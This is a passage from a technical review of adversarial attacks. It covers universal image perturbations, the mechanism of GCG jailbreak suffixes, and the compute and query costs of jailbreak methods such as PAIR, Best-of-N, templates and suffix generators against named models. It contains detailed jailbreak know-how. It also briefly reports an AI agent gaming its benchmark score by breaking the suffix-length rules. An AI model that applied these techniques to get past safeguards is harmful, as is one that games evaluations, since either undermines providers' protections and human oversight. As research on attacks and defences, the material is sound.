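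Perturbations optimised for a single photograph gave the opposite result. The scores for the combination stayed closer to those of the photograph, and the perturbation alone resembled noise. Zhang and colleagues inferred that such a perturbation forms recognisable features only when combined with its own image, which would explain why it has so little effect on other images.

If photographs serve only as background, an attacker should be able to optimise a pattern on almost any collection of them. Zhang and colleagues optimised patterns on one public collection of object photographs and another of places, then tested them on ImageNet with the network VGG16. Averaged over eight target labels, the patterns made from objects produced the chosen label for about 75% of the test photographs, and those made from places did so for about 73%. Patterns made from ImageNet itself were only marginally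 better overall. Plain white images and random noise worked less well as training backgrounds, so real photographs do contribute something that noise lacks. The effect was also weaker for patterns with no particular target label.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found more direct signs of features in universal perturbations. They used targeted patterns and photographs from ten broad categories. When magnified, the universal patterns contained shapes such as the heads of birds and dogs. When the researchers tested small patches of the patterns separately, those that looked most like the target category had the highest success rates. Universal patterns also kept part of their effect when shifted, whereas shifting a perturbation made for one image by more than eight pixels reduced its success to chance.

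Neither account predicts all of these results. A curved boundary does not require the pattern to look like a bird, or to work after it has been moved across the picture. The idea that patterns are features gives no reason to expect random mixtures of the most curved directions to change 85% of labels.

An earlier experiment partly reconciles them. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found the most curved directions for each category and removed everything else from the test images. In many cases, the networks needed only a fairly small number of these directions to classify the images about as well as before. The flattest directions had almost no influence on the label. Moving an image along a curved direction also changed the score of the associated category in much the same way whatever the image showed. For example, adding one faint diamond-striped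 pattern led a small network to label a deer and many other pictures as frogs.

The curved directions thus appear to be features that the network normally uses, and the two accounts describe largely the same directions. A developer therefore can't delete them without also reducing the network's accuracy. Jetley and colleagues shrank and re-enlarged the input images of the classifier AlexNet, which discards some of the directions. Perturbations made for single images then worked on about 42% of images instead of all of them, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 58% to 48%. Perturbations ten times as strong, which were still hard to see, worked on 88%.

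These measurements all come from classifiers, most of them small or long out of use. Universal patterns against vision-language models plausibly work in the same way, because those models' encoders also turn pictures into features.

### How a suffix crowds out the request

For text, researchers can trace how a suffix acts inside the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this with their 1,200 single-request GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. They wanted to know why the strongest suffixes worked on up to 60% of the 741 test requests while others worked on hardly any.

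In a language model, attention carries information from one token position to another. Chat software inserts a few fixed template tokens between the user's text and the reply, and the model computes the first word of its reply from the last of these tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Almost every attack failed when they blocked the path to the template tokens, while blocking the other paths only occasionally made an attack fail.

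The path might matter only because it makes the model start with an affirmative phrase. To test this, the researchers wrote the affirmative phrase into the reply themselves and blocked the path again. This still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes, so the suffix must also influence what comes after the phrase.

In the patching test, which went in the other direction, the researchers matched 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests. They then reran each failed prompt, replacing the output of the attention layers at the template tokens with the values from the successful run. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Also replacing the values at the first few tokens of the reply raised the success rate only slightly. The path from the suffix to the template tokens is therefore necessary for these jailbreaks and, in most cases, sufficient.

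To measure how strongly the suffix acts along this path, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. At the last template token, the attention output $Y$ of a layer is the sum of contributions $Y_i$ from all the tokens so far. The score of the suffix is

$$D_{\text{suffix}}=\frac{\left\langle\sum_{i\in\text{suffix}}Y_i,\;Y\right\rangle}{\|Y\|^2}$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which here measures how much of the suffix's contribution points in the same direction as the total. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, so if the suffix scores 0.9, the request and the rest of the prompt together score 0.1.

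GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as random text, formatting instructions and hand-written jailbreaks. In some layers they accounted for nearly all of the attention output, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing. This resembles the finding for images, where the pattern determines the scores and the photograph has little effect. The resemblance is limited because a jailbroken model still has to answer the particular request, which it can do because the tokens of the reply can draw on the request directly.

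Suffixes with higher dominance tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and average dominance was 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest, which leaves much of the variation between suffixes unexplained. The pattern persisted among only the attacks that ended in refusal, so high dominance was not just a by-product of success.

Two interventions provide better evidence that dominance contributes to universality. In the first, the researchers changed the GCG loss to also reward attention from the template tokens to the suffix. The search still used only one request and needed no more computation than ordinary GCG. The table gives the average share of requests on which the resulting suffixes worked.

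| Model | Ordinary single-request search | Search that also rewards dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% |

The largest gain, nearly fivefold, was on Llama-3.1, but it started from a very low rate, and the average suffix still failed on nine out of ten requests. The researchers also compared ten such searches with one universal search over ten requests, which takes the same amount of computation. In eight of nine comparisons, at least one of the ten suffixes worked on more requests than the universal suffix. An attacker would have to test all ten to find it.

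The second intervention was a defence that cut the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens by 90% during generation. On a set of about 1,500 GCG prompts, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama-3.1. Scores on two tests of ordinary usefulness fell by at most about two percentage points. The suffixes came from searches against the unprotected models, so the experiment does not measure resistance to an attacker who optimises against the defence.

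The causal tests support the mechanism for GCG suffixes on small open models. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other kinds of jailbreak, and applying it to much larger commercial models would be conjecture.

### Why universality has a price

A shared perturbation can exploit only what its inputs have in common. For very small perturbations, the loss changes almost in proportion to the perturbation, so a short calculation gives the size of the penalty. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for input $i$, scaled to length 1, and let $c$ be the average cosine similarity between the gradients of different inputs. This is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated on average. A perturbation made for one input can follow that input's gradient exactly. The best shared perturbation of the same length follows the average gradient, and it reduces the average loss by only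 a fraction

$$\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\right\|=\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

of what separate perturbations achieve. For 25 inputs with unrelated gradients, this is 20%. With an average similarity of 0.25 it is 53%, and it never falls below 50% however many inputs the attacker adds. Universal perturbations are possible because the gradients share some directions, and they are weaker because the rest of each gradient goes unused.

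Real searches take many steps over a curved loss surface, so the formula is only approximate. Park and colleagues measured how much input-specific information is lost in another way. They perturbed photographs towards randomly chosen categories, relabelled each photograph with its new category and trained a fresh network on the result. Because the categories were random, only the perturbations carried information about the new labels. They then tested the network on unaltered photographs, and its accuracy showed how much useful information the perturbations had contained. With ten categories, guessing would give about 10%.

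| Photographs sharing one perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Sharing a perturbation between two photographs removed a good deal of its information, and sharing it among 32 removed most of it. Choosing photographs that were more alike hardly helped, and accuracy reached only 27% even when they all came from one narrow category, such as terriers. This experiment measures the information in a perturbation, not how often an attack succeeds, but it supports the idea that universal patterns rely on a few crude features and miss the many subtle ones that a separate search for each photograph can use.

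Conflicting gradients also make the search less effective. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, studied a version of PGD that computes each step from a small batch of images. Because PGD moves every pixel by a fixed amount, only the sign of each gradient value counts. If one batch gives a pixel a gradient of 0.70 and the next gives it −0.01, the two steps cancel, even though the first gradient is 70 times as large in magnitude. Larger batches give steadier gradients, but the researchers found that very large ones produced patterns that worked less well on new images. Their method adds up the gradients from many small batches before taking the sign.

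*DRIFT* (2026) measures such a conflict in a more recent kind of model, which controls a robot by removing noise from a planned movement over several steps. The attack places an adversarial patch in the camera's view. When the researchers optimised the patch against three of the steps at once, it succeeded 92% of the time, but with ten steps the rate fell to 15%. Removing the conflicting parts of the gradients raised these rates to 100% and 31%. Although the conflict was between stages of one task rather than between different inputs, the experiment shows that a compromise between several objectives can greatly weaken a perturbation, and that better optimisation recovers only some of the loss.

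A universal search can also overfit, producing a pattern that depends on peculiarities of its training images. Liu and colleagues compared searches using 10,000 and 500 training images on five older classifiers. With ordinary batch-wise PGD, the average share of new images whose labels changed fell from about 93% with the larger set to 63% with the smaller one. AlexNet lost less than four percentage points, while the deeper ResNet152 dropped from 91% to 23%. The researchers' own method averaged 79% with 500 images, so part of the drop under PGD came from the search method rather than the shortage of images. Adding images beyond a certain number brought no improvement. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports further gains from varying the model as well as the images during the search, including when images are scarce.

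A GCG search over several requests also adds up gradients, so it may suffer from the same conflicts. Consistent with this, Ben-Tov and colleagues found that on Llama-3.1, more than a third of the suffixes from single-request searches worked on more requests than the suffix from a joint search over ten requests. But they did not measure the gradients, and the joint search could have done worse for other reasons.

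A universal perturbation does not always have a lower measured success rate than perturbations made for each input, because the separate searches can fail to find ones that work. *FlipJev* (2026) describes black-box attacks on Jev, a model that makes decisions such as assigning a document to a category. One universal suffix per dataset changed the decision for 43% of 264 new documents, while separate searches with 2,000 queries each succeeded for 32% of their targets. The universal suffix did better on four of the nine datasets, and on one of them the difference was 63% to 5%. A suffix that works on many documents would also have worked on most of the individual targets, so the separate searches must have missed suffixes that existed. Each universal search could try 5,000 candidates, and the searches on single documents may have been too short to find one.

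## Measured costs of attacks on text prompts

Researchers have measured how many FLOPs, how many calls to the victim model and how much running time attacks on text prompts require. An attack that requires little of one can require a lot of another.

### Success as a function of computation

In June 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three attacks, GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, on a common FLOP scale. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request after each failed attempt, using the target model's last reply. JailBroken disguises the request by inserting it into a template picked at random from eight written by hand. The researchers ran all three attacks on nine open models, and tested suffixes optimised on a small model against a tenth. They used the 200 requests in HarmBench and the 100 in JailbreakBench, another standard collection, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.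 Each attack had at most ten steps per request and stopped as soon as the judge model judged a reply harmful.

For every step limit $\lambda$, they calculated the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded, $R(\lambda)$, and the average computation per request, $\bar C(\lambda)$:

$$R(\lambda)=\frac{\#\{i:\ t_i\le\lambda\}}{n},\qquad \bar C(\lambda)=\frac{C_1(\lambda)+\dots+C_n(\lambda)}{n}$$

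Here $n$ is the number of trials, and $t_i$ is the step at which trial $i$ first succeeded. $C_i(\lambda)$ is the computation that trial $i$ used up to its first success, or over all $\lambda$ steps if it had not succeeded by then. Plotting $R$ against $\bar C$ gives a risk-compute curve. The table shows the average computation, in trillions of FLOPs, at which each curve first reached 50% on HarmBench. For attacks that never reached 50%, it gives the success rate after ten steps. The averages are per request attempted, so the computation per success is about twice as high.

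| Model | GCG | PAIR (rewriting) | JailBroken (templates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base model | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, instruction tuning | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52 |
| Tulu 3 8B, then preference training | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3 8B, then reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
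| Qwen3-4B | Not reached (36%) | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 | 45 | 25 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion FLOPs, PAIR 39 trillion and the templates 23 trillion. The templates used the least compute on every model. They are written beforehand to fit any request, so they involve no search.

GCG used twenty times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, while the template attack used less than three times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model much more against attacks that need a lot of compute than against those that need little. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each GCG step on it takes about 15 times as much compute, regardless of how well the model resists. Only the remaining factor of 1.3 reflects additional steps. The largest model did resist more often, with GCG's success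 rate after ten steps falling from 99% to 73%. The template attack's compute may have grown so little because it includes the judge, which was the same size for every victim model. Ten replies from the smallest model take at most about 3 trillion FLOPs, so the judge must account for most of the 8 trillion reported.

The judge's compute also makes the ratios between attacks uncertain. One reading by the judge takes 32 trillion FLOPs, as calculated earlier. This is more than the entire 23 trillion reported for templates on Qwen2.5-7B, so the published totals cannot include readings of that length. For a 7-billion-parameter model and a 250-token reply, a GCG step takes about 6 times as much compute as a template attempt if the judge reads 2,000 tokens each time, and 53 times as much without the judge. The ratio is closer to 53 for an attacker who reads the replies in person. On a single GPU,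 GCG took 3 to 10 hours per model for the 200 requests, and the other two attacks took half an hour to an hour.

Ten steps is very short for GCG, which usually runs for 500 or more. At roughly 200 trillion FLOPs per step, 400 trillion is enough for about two steps per request. The attack therefore succeeded on half of the requests after a couple of token replacements, and Qwen2.5-7B probably refused many of them only weakly. The results are weak evidence about the compute needed to break a firm refusal, and "not reached" in the table means only that ten steps were not enough.

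The comparison of training stages is more informative, because the four Tulu 3 models are the same size and a step takes about the same compute on each. The model was most resistant after instruction tuning. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then undid part of the gain. The success rate of templates after ten steps rose from 50% after instruction tuning to 67% after preference training and 90% after reinforcement learning. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few adversarial prompts and that simple right-or-wrong rewards gave too little weight to refusals.

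Additional safety training had mixed effects. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, which its developers trained on adversarial requests in ordinary language, resisted PAIR better than the standard Qwen3-4B. PAIR's success rate after ten steps was 75%, compared with 98% against the standard model. But GCG succeeded more often against the SafeRL model, with a rate of 67% compared with 36%. The effort needed to break the SafeRL model with templates varied about fivefold by type of harm, and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime.

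Suffixes from Qwen2.5-0.5B worked on 15% of requests on Qwen3-8B, and further steps on the small model soon stopped helping. This result is harder to interpret because the study's methods description lists a different source model, a version of Tulu 3. Results on the two request collections agreed closely, with rank correlations of at least 0.91, so the choice of requests seems to matter less than the step limit and the judge.

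### Equal numbers of calls to the victim

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures an attack's resource use mainly by its calls to the victim model, and counts calls to the attacker's own model separately. It uses calls rather than FLOPs as the main measure because two attacks with equal FLOPs may send very different numbers of prompts to the victim, and because outsiders cannot count FLOPs on a closed model. In August 2026, He, Wen and colleagues compared eleven black-box attacks with up to 100 calls per HarmBench request. The victims were two Llama 3.1 models, two open gpt-oss models from OpenAI, and GPT-4o. An attack succeeded on a request if at least one call produced a harmful reply. The table shows averages over the five victims for six of the attacks.

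| Attack | Method | Success rate | Average calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CipherChat | 5 fixed templates | 88.5% | At most 5 |
| CodeAttack | 8 fixed templates | 90.7% | At most 8 |
| Best-of-N | Random variations of the prompt | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| PAIR | Rewriting by a language model | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| TAP | Rewriting with a branching search | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| ReNeLLM | Rewriting within invented scenarios | 98.7% | 3.9 |

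The ranking of attacks depends on the number of calls allowed. On the smaller Llama model, TAP had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, but after 100 calls Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. A single CodeAttack template succeeded on 62% of requests with one call, a rate that PAIR and Best-of-N had not matched after ten calls. A paper that reports only a final success rate can therefore make almost any of these attacks look best by choosing a suitable call limit.

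ReNeLLM's low number of victim calls is also misleading on its own, because the attack may first call the attacker's model many times to rewrite a prompt. PAIR makes far fewer calls to the attacker's model but sends more prompts to the victim. None of the attacks that rely on a language model was best on both measures. He et al. then built an attack that combines one rewriting pass with templates and random variation. It succeeded on most requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls and needed about seven calls to the attacker's model per request.

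Fixed templates thus did better than most attacks that tailor the prompt to each request, but the eight templates of another attack, DeepInception, worked on only 24% of requests. The tailored attacks were also unreliable across target models. One of them, Rainbow Teaming, succeeded on 98% of requests to the larger Llama model and on none to one of the gpt-oss models. The templates were public before the experiment, so the comparison doesn't measure how long they would keep working if developers trained against them.

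### When random sampling pays

Best-of-N is the simplest attack that treats each prompt separately. It makes random changes to the prompt and submits each version until one works. If every attempt has the same probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p=3\%$, 23 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. With $p=0.01\%$, it takes almost 7,000. Requests differ greatly in $p$, so attacks succeed early on the easy ones, and the number of attempts needed for the rest rises steeply.

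The theory in *Escaping Alignment* separates two kinds of repetition: new variations of the prompt, $N$, and repeated replies to the same variation, $M$. The expected success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N,M)=\Big\langle 1-\Big[\big\langle(1-p_{b,a})^{M}\big\rangle_{a}\Big]^{N}\Big\rangle_{b},\qquad p_{b,a}=\min\!\big(1,\;e^{-\alpha_b-\eta_{b,a}/T}\big)$$

The inner average runs over variations $a$ and the outer one over requests $b$. Each request has a fixed barrier $\alpha_b$, each variation adds a random barrier $\eta_{b,a}$, and $T$ is the sampling temperature, which sets how random the replies are. At first, another reply to the same variation is as useful as a new variation. Once the number of replies per variation, $M$, approaches $e^{\alpha}$ for a typical request, further replies add less and less. Among the safety-trained models, this point ranged from about two replies for Llama-3.1-8B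 to 15 for Gemma-2-9B. Repeating replies to save computation therefore makes sense only up to that point.

The theory describes the whole surface of success rates with five numbers per model. For two Qwen2.5 models, predictions based on up to 100 variations estimated the share of requests that would survive as many as 10,000 variations, with an average error of about 23%. An earlier statistical model was off by 66% on one Qwen2.5 model and 95% on the other. The theory also contradicts earlier findings that success follows a power law in $N$, which many researchers use to estimate risk at large budgets from small experiments.

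The absolute rates are much less certain than the shape of the curve. One automated judge labelled 4.4% of the replies harmful, while another labelled 0.3% of the same replies harmful. Human readers agreed with 14% of the first judge's "harmful" labels and 79% of the second's. Most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal token vectors, which requires white-box access, but a test that changed individual characters showed the same pattern.

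The theory does not cover GCG or PAIR, because each of their steps depends on the last, so it can't be used to determine whether sampling or searching takes less compute. The per-step estimates given earlier allow a rough comparison. For a model with 7 billion parameters, generating 10,000 replies of 250 tokens takes $3.5\times10^{16}$ FLOPs, less than 40% of the compute for a 500-step GCG search. If an 8-billion-parameter judge processes 2,000 tokens for each reply, the total rises to $3.6\times10^{17}$ FLOPs, almost four times the compute for the search.

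### Cheaper searches

GCG normally keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss, but Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found many working suffixes among those it had discarded. A suffix with a low average loss over the target answer can still fail if the loss on the first token is high, because the model then starts with a refusal and keeps refusing. When Liao and Sun tested every candidate from the search, success on 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 20% to 77%.

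Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, changed the loss to give more weight to tokens with a high loss and added a penalty for wording typical of refusals. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average search fell from 534 steps to 41, and the success rate rose from 66% to 99.5%. The reductions were smaller on models that GCG already broke easily, from 81 steps to 38 on Mistral-7B and from 19 to 4 on Vicuna-7B. Each step still tests 256 candidates. Wang and Qi list their 41 steps beside PAIR's 34 calls on the same model, but the two figures do not represent similar amounts of computation.

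A better starting point can also shorten the work. Hsu, Su and Chen (2025), in *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts*, look for a small set of prompts $Q$ such that at least one of them suits each request:

$$\min_{Q}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\ \min_{q\in Q}\ \mathcal{L}(x,q,y)$$

Here $x$ is a request and $y$ its target answer. If $Q$ contains a single prompt, this is the universal objective, and if it contains one prompt per request, it is per-instance optimisation. On Llama-2-7B, such a set of prompts succeeded on 47% of new requests within ten attempts, compared with 6% for a trained generator called AdvPrompter. When Hsu and colleagues required the prompts to read more naturally, success fell by more than ten percentage points on both Llama models they tested, but starting from handwritten templates recovered much of the loss. All three search methods they compared tended to work best when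 started from the researchers' own templates, so part of the saving in computation came from human work.

Testing candidates accounts for about 98% of the computation in a GCG step, so testing fewer reduces the computation almost proportionally. An attacker can screen candidates on a small model and test only the most promising on the victim model. For example, screening 128 candidates on a model with half a billion parameters takes as much computation as testing nine on a model with 7 billion. If 16 of the 128 are then tested on the larger model, the step takes about a fifth of the computation needed when all 128 are tested there. The saving shrinks if screening on the small model discards good candidates and the search needs more steps. Other methods represent each token as an adjustable mixture of many tokens, so they can follow the gradient directly and avoid most of the tests.

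An attacker can also replace one long search with many short ones and continue only the best. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Breadth Beats Depth* for a universal suffix, which they optimised on 20 requests and tested on 200. Success on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 44% to 79%, while the search time fell from 471 to 195 minutes. They attribute the time saving to their staged search, but both versions made 500 updates in total, so they should have used about the same number of FLOPs. The higher success rate is therefore better evidence for their method than the shorter time. Part of the improvement in success came from how they chose among the finished suffixes, because they gave extra weight to the requests that were hardest to break.

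AI agents can now design the search algorithm as well. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started with 33 published methods, wrote a new one, ran it within a fixed FLOP budget, studied the result and tried again. With equal computation, the best new algorithm got 80% of 40 harmful requests past an open model that checks messages for harmful content, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. The agents developed other algorithms on the task of making three small models produce random strings. These algorithms also worked for prompt injection, in which planted text overrides the user's instructions. They succeeded in all 50 tests against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist such attacks, while the best earlier method reached 82% after automatic tuning.

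Most of this progress came from combining and tuning existing methods. The few new ideas were mainly ways to free a stuck search. When one agent started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. Late in one run, an agent began to game the score, for instance by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed. This did not help on new requests.

Developing the algorithms takes a fixed amount of compute. A run of 100 experiments, each with five targets and up to $10^{17}$ FLOPs per target, could take $5\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, about as much as 540 GCG searches of 500 steps, not counting the agents' own computation. The attacker still has to run the resulting algorithm for every new prompt. But an update to the victim model can make a suffix obsolete without making the algorithm obsolete, so the attacker can spread the initial compute over many models and versions.

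### Learned generators and who pays for them

Liao and Sun trained AmpleGCG, an early suffix generator from 2024, on the suffixes that GCG had discarded. AmpleGCG can produce as many suffixes for a harmful request as the attacker wants. The table compares it with both kinds of GCG search on the same 100 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Method | Success with one suffix | Success if any of many suffixes works | Time for 100 requests |
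|---|---|---|---|
| Separate GCG searches | 1% | 16% (192,000 suffixes per request) | 122 hours |
| One universal GCG search | 39% | 94% (257 suffixes) | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | Not given | 99% (200 suffixes per request) | 6 minutes |

The test set favoured the generator, because Liao and Sun drew 56 of the 100 requests from those on which separate GCG searches had already failed. On the other 44, the single universal suffix worked for 24 requests, while the separate searches worked for one, or for 16 if all their candidates are counted. The six minutes also exclude the time spent finding training examples, for which the researchers had run separate searches on 445 requests, including those 56. At the pace of the test, those searches would take about 540 hours on one GPU.

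*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, November 2026) describes a newer generator that is smaller and faster. It is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each training suffix into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it. Once it is trained, the attacker feeds it random numbers, which it turns into new suffixes. Unlike AmpleGCG, it does not use the request. Producing 100 suffixes took 0.04 seconds per prompt, compared with 3.46 seconds for AmpleGCG-Plus, a later version of AmpleGCG. A GCG search took 367 seconds.

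These times cover only writing the suffixes. The attacker must also try them on the victim model, which in this test was Llama-2-13b-chat. Generating a hundred 250-token replies with a model of that size takes about $6.5\times10^{14}$ FLOPs, or roughly three to seven seconds on an A100 at the speeds given earlier. Including this step reduces the 85-fold advantage over AmpleGCG-Plus to about twofold or less. Against a closed model, the number of calls would probably matter more than the time spent writing or trying suffixes.

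Rajput and Subramanyam count a request as broken if any of the $N$ suffixes works. The table shows how the success rate on Llama-2-13b-chat changes with $N$. For comparison, the last row gives the rate expected if every suffix had an independent 5% chance of working on every request.

| Suffixes tried per request | 1 | 15 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured success | 5% | 48% | 73% | 84% | 96% |
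| $1-0.95^N$ | 5% | 54% | 72% | 92% | 99% |

The results in the two rows are close, so the generator behaves much like Best-of-N with a better supply of variations. The comparison with GCG is uneven because GCG tried only one suffix per request. GCG succeeded on 22% of requests, while the generator succeeded on 5% when it was also limited to one suffix. The generator is the better choice for an attacker who can make many cheap calls, but not for one who expects the victim's provider to notice repeated attempts.

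To explain why a generator can match the attack it learned from, Rajput and Subramanyam give a bound. Let $J(s)$ be the share of requests on which suffix $s$ works, $p_A$ the distribution of the training suffixes and $p_\theta$ that of the generated ones. Then

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_\theta}[J(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_A}[J(s)]\,\big|\ \le\ \|p_\theta-p_A\|_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

The right side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of suffixes. The bound holds because $J$ lies between 0 and 1, and it applies to the average success of a single suffix. For $N$ independent suffixes the limit is $1-(1-d)^N$, where $d$ is the distance, so with $d=0.01$ and $N=100$ the success rates could differ by up to 63 percentage points.

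A larger problem is that $p_A$ contains only the 1,686 training suffixes. If 90% of the generated suffixes are new, the distance is at least 0.9 and the bound guarantees almost nothing. The method's purpose is to generate new suffixes, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments. In the most direct test, on GPT-4o, the generator succeeded on 45% of 100 requests, and random draws from the training suffixes succeeded on 32%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so it is uncertain how much the generator adds to the training suffixes.

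Ben-Tov and colleagues generated that collection with GCG searches for their study of how suffixes work. At one search per suffix and the 367 seconds that GCG needed on Llama-2-13b-chat, all 1,686 suffixes would have taken about 170 hours. If the hardware was similar, this is an upper estimate, because some suffixes are intermediate results from the same search and the models they attacked were smaller. Anyone who downloads the collection can skip these searches, but newly trained models may require new ones. Rajput and Subramanyam expect effective suffixes to change as safety training does, which would require new searches and retraining.

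### Prompts for image generators

Providers of text-to-image models often check the prompt before generation and the picture afterwards, so an altered prompt has to pass these filters and still produce the forbidden picture. Fully testing each candidate prompt requires generating a picture, which takes many passes through the denoising network. An attacker with access to the text encoder can avoid most of this work by searching for prompts whose encodings are close to that of the blocked prompt, and generating pictures only for the best few. With an encoder of 120 million parameters, a 77-token text and 128 candidates, a GCG-style step takes about 2.4 trillion FLOPs, 1/75 of the compute in the earlier example with a 7-billion-parameter language model. But the attacker has to search again for each new picture because every blocked prompt has its own encoding, whereas an attack on a chatbot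 can use an affirmative opening as the target for every request.

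## Experiments with one perturbation for many images

Searching separately for each image takes less compute than searching separately for each prompt, so an attacker saves less by reusing an image pattern than by reusing a suffix. Reuse matters most to attackers who have a very large number of photographs, or who don't see the photographs before they reach the victim model. Experiments from 2026 show how much lower the success rate is when one pattern is reused across images.

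### One pattern for each target image

Lu and colleagues built TarVRoM, a universal attack meant to make a commercial model describe any photograph as if it were a chosen target image. For each of 100 target images, they computed one perturbation on 20 photographs, with a budget of 16/255, and tested it on 30 others. Success again means that the victim model's descriptions of the perturbed photograph and the target have a similarity rating above 0.3. In the table, "own" means the 20 photographs used to compute the perturbation and "new" means the 30 others.

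| Attack | GPT-4o: own | GPT-4o: new | Gemini 2.0: own | Gemini 2.0: new | Claude Sonnet 4.5: own | Claude Sonnet 4.5: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack (per image) | 91.2% | 3.4% | 80.3% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| FOA-Attack (per image) | 93.0% | 3.3% | 85.4% | 3.1% | 18.0% | 2.6% |
| AnyAttack (learned generator) | 6.2% | 6.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| UnivIntruder (universal, text target) | 15.0% | 17.9% | 15.0% | 21.1% | 9.2% | 10.9% |
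| FOA-Attack adapted to a shared pattern | 66.7% | 38.0% | 61.3% | 36.8% | 13.8% | 8.7% |
| TarVRoM (universal) | 85.5% | 61.7% | 75.5% | 56.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% |

The results for FOA-Attack and TarVRoM on Gemini 2.0 are similar to those given earlier for GPT-4o. But on Claude, the universal pattern did better than every per-image attack, even on the photographs those attacks were optimized on. A per-image search can fit the attacker's surrogate encoders more closely, but this does not guarantee that the perturbation will work on another model.

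UnivIntruder did slightly better on new photographs than on the ones used to fit its perturbation, so it did not overfit. The test puts UnivIntruder at a disadvantage, though, because the method steers the model towards a written description, while the judge compares the result with a target image.

Universal perturbations also produced weaker successes. On new photographs, the average similarity on GPT-4o was 0.27, including failures. The 61.7% of attacks that succeeded could have averaged at most about 0.44, even if every failure scored zero, compared with about 0.6 for FOA-Attack's successes on its own photographs. TarVRoM got at least one of the target's three keywords into 52.0% of GPT-4o's descriptions of new photographs, at least two into 34.5%, and all three into about 10%. An attacker who only needs the model to mention a cat can therefore expect to succeed far more often than one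 who needs it to describe the whole scene.

### Reducing the noise in the search

At each step, both per-image attacks in the table take a random crop of the photograph and a random crop of the target, then change the photograph so that a surrogate encoder gives the two crops more similar representations. A search for a universal perturbation also picks the photograph at random, which adds a third source of randomness. Lu and colleagues found that the gradients then vary so much between steps that the search keeps changing direction.

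Even crops of a single photograph can produce nearly unrelated gradients. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that when two crops of the same picture overlapped by 60%, the cosine similarity of their gradients was below 0.1. Most current encoders cut an image into a fixed grid of squares, so a small shift changes the contents of every square and the way the encoder combines them. In this respect, a per-image attack that uses crops is a small version of the search for a universal perturbation, with crops in place of photographs.

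Averaging the gradients from several crops reduces the noise. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient $g_k$ from one crop, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts of the gradients, the variance of the average over $K$ crops is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

If the crops are unrelated, $\bar\rho$ is zero and four crops cut the variance to a quarter. If $\bar\rho$ is 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, four crops cut the variance to 40% and sixteen to 25%, but it stays above 20% however many crops are used. Lu and colleagues give the simpler formula for independent views, and they average over views of the target instead of crops of the photograph. Their measurements show the same kind of limit. On GPT-4o, success on new photographs rose from 42.0% with two views to 61.7% with four, but was 64.7% with eight and 61.7%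 with sixteen.

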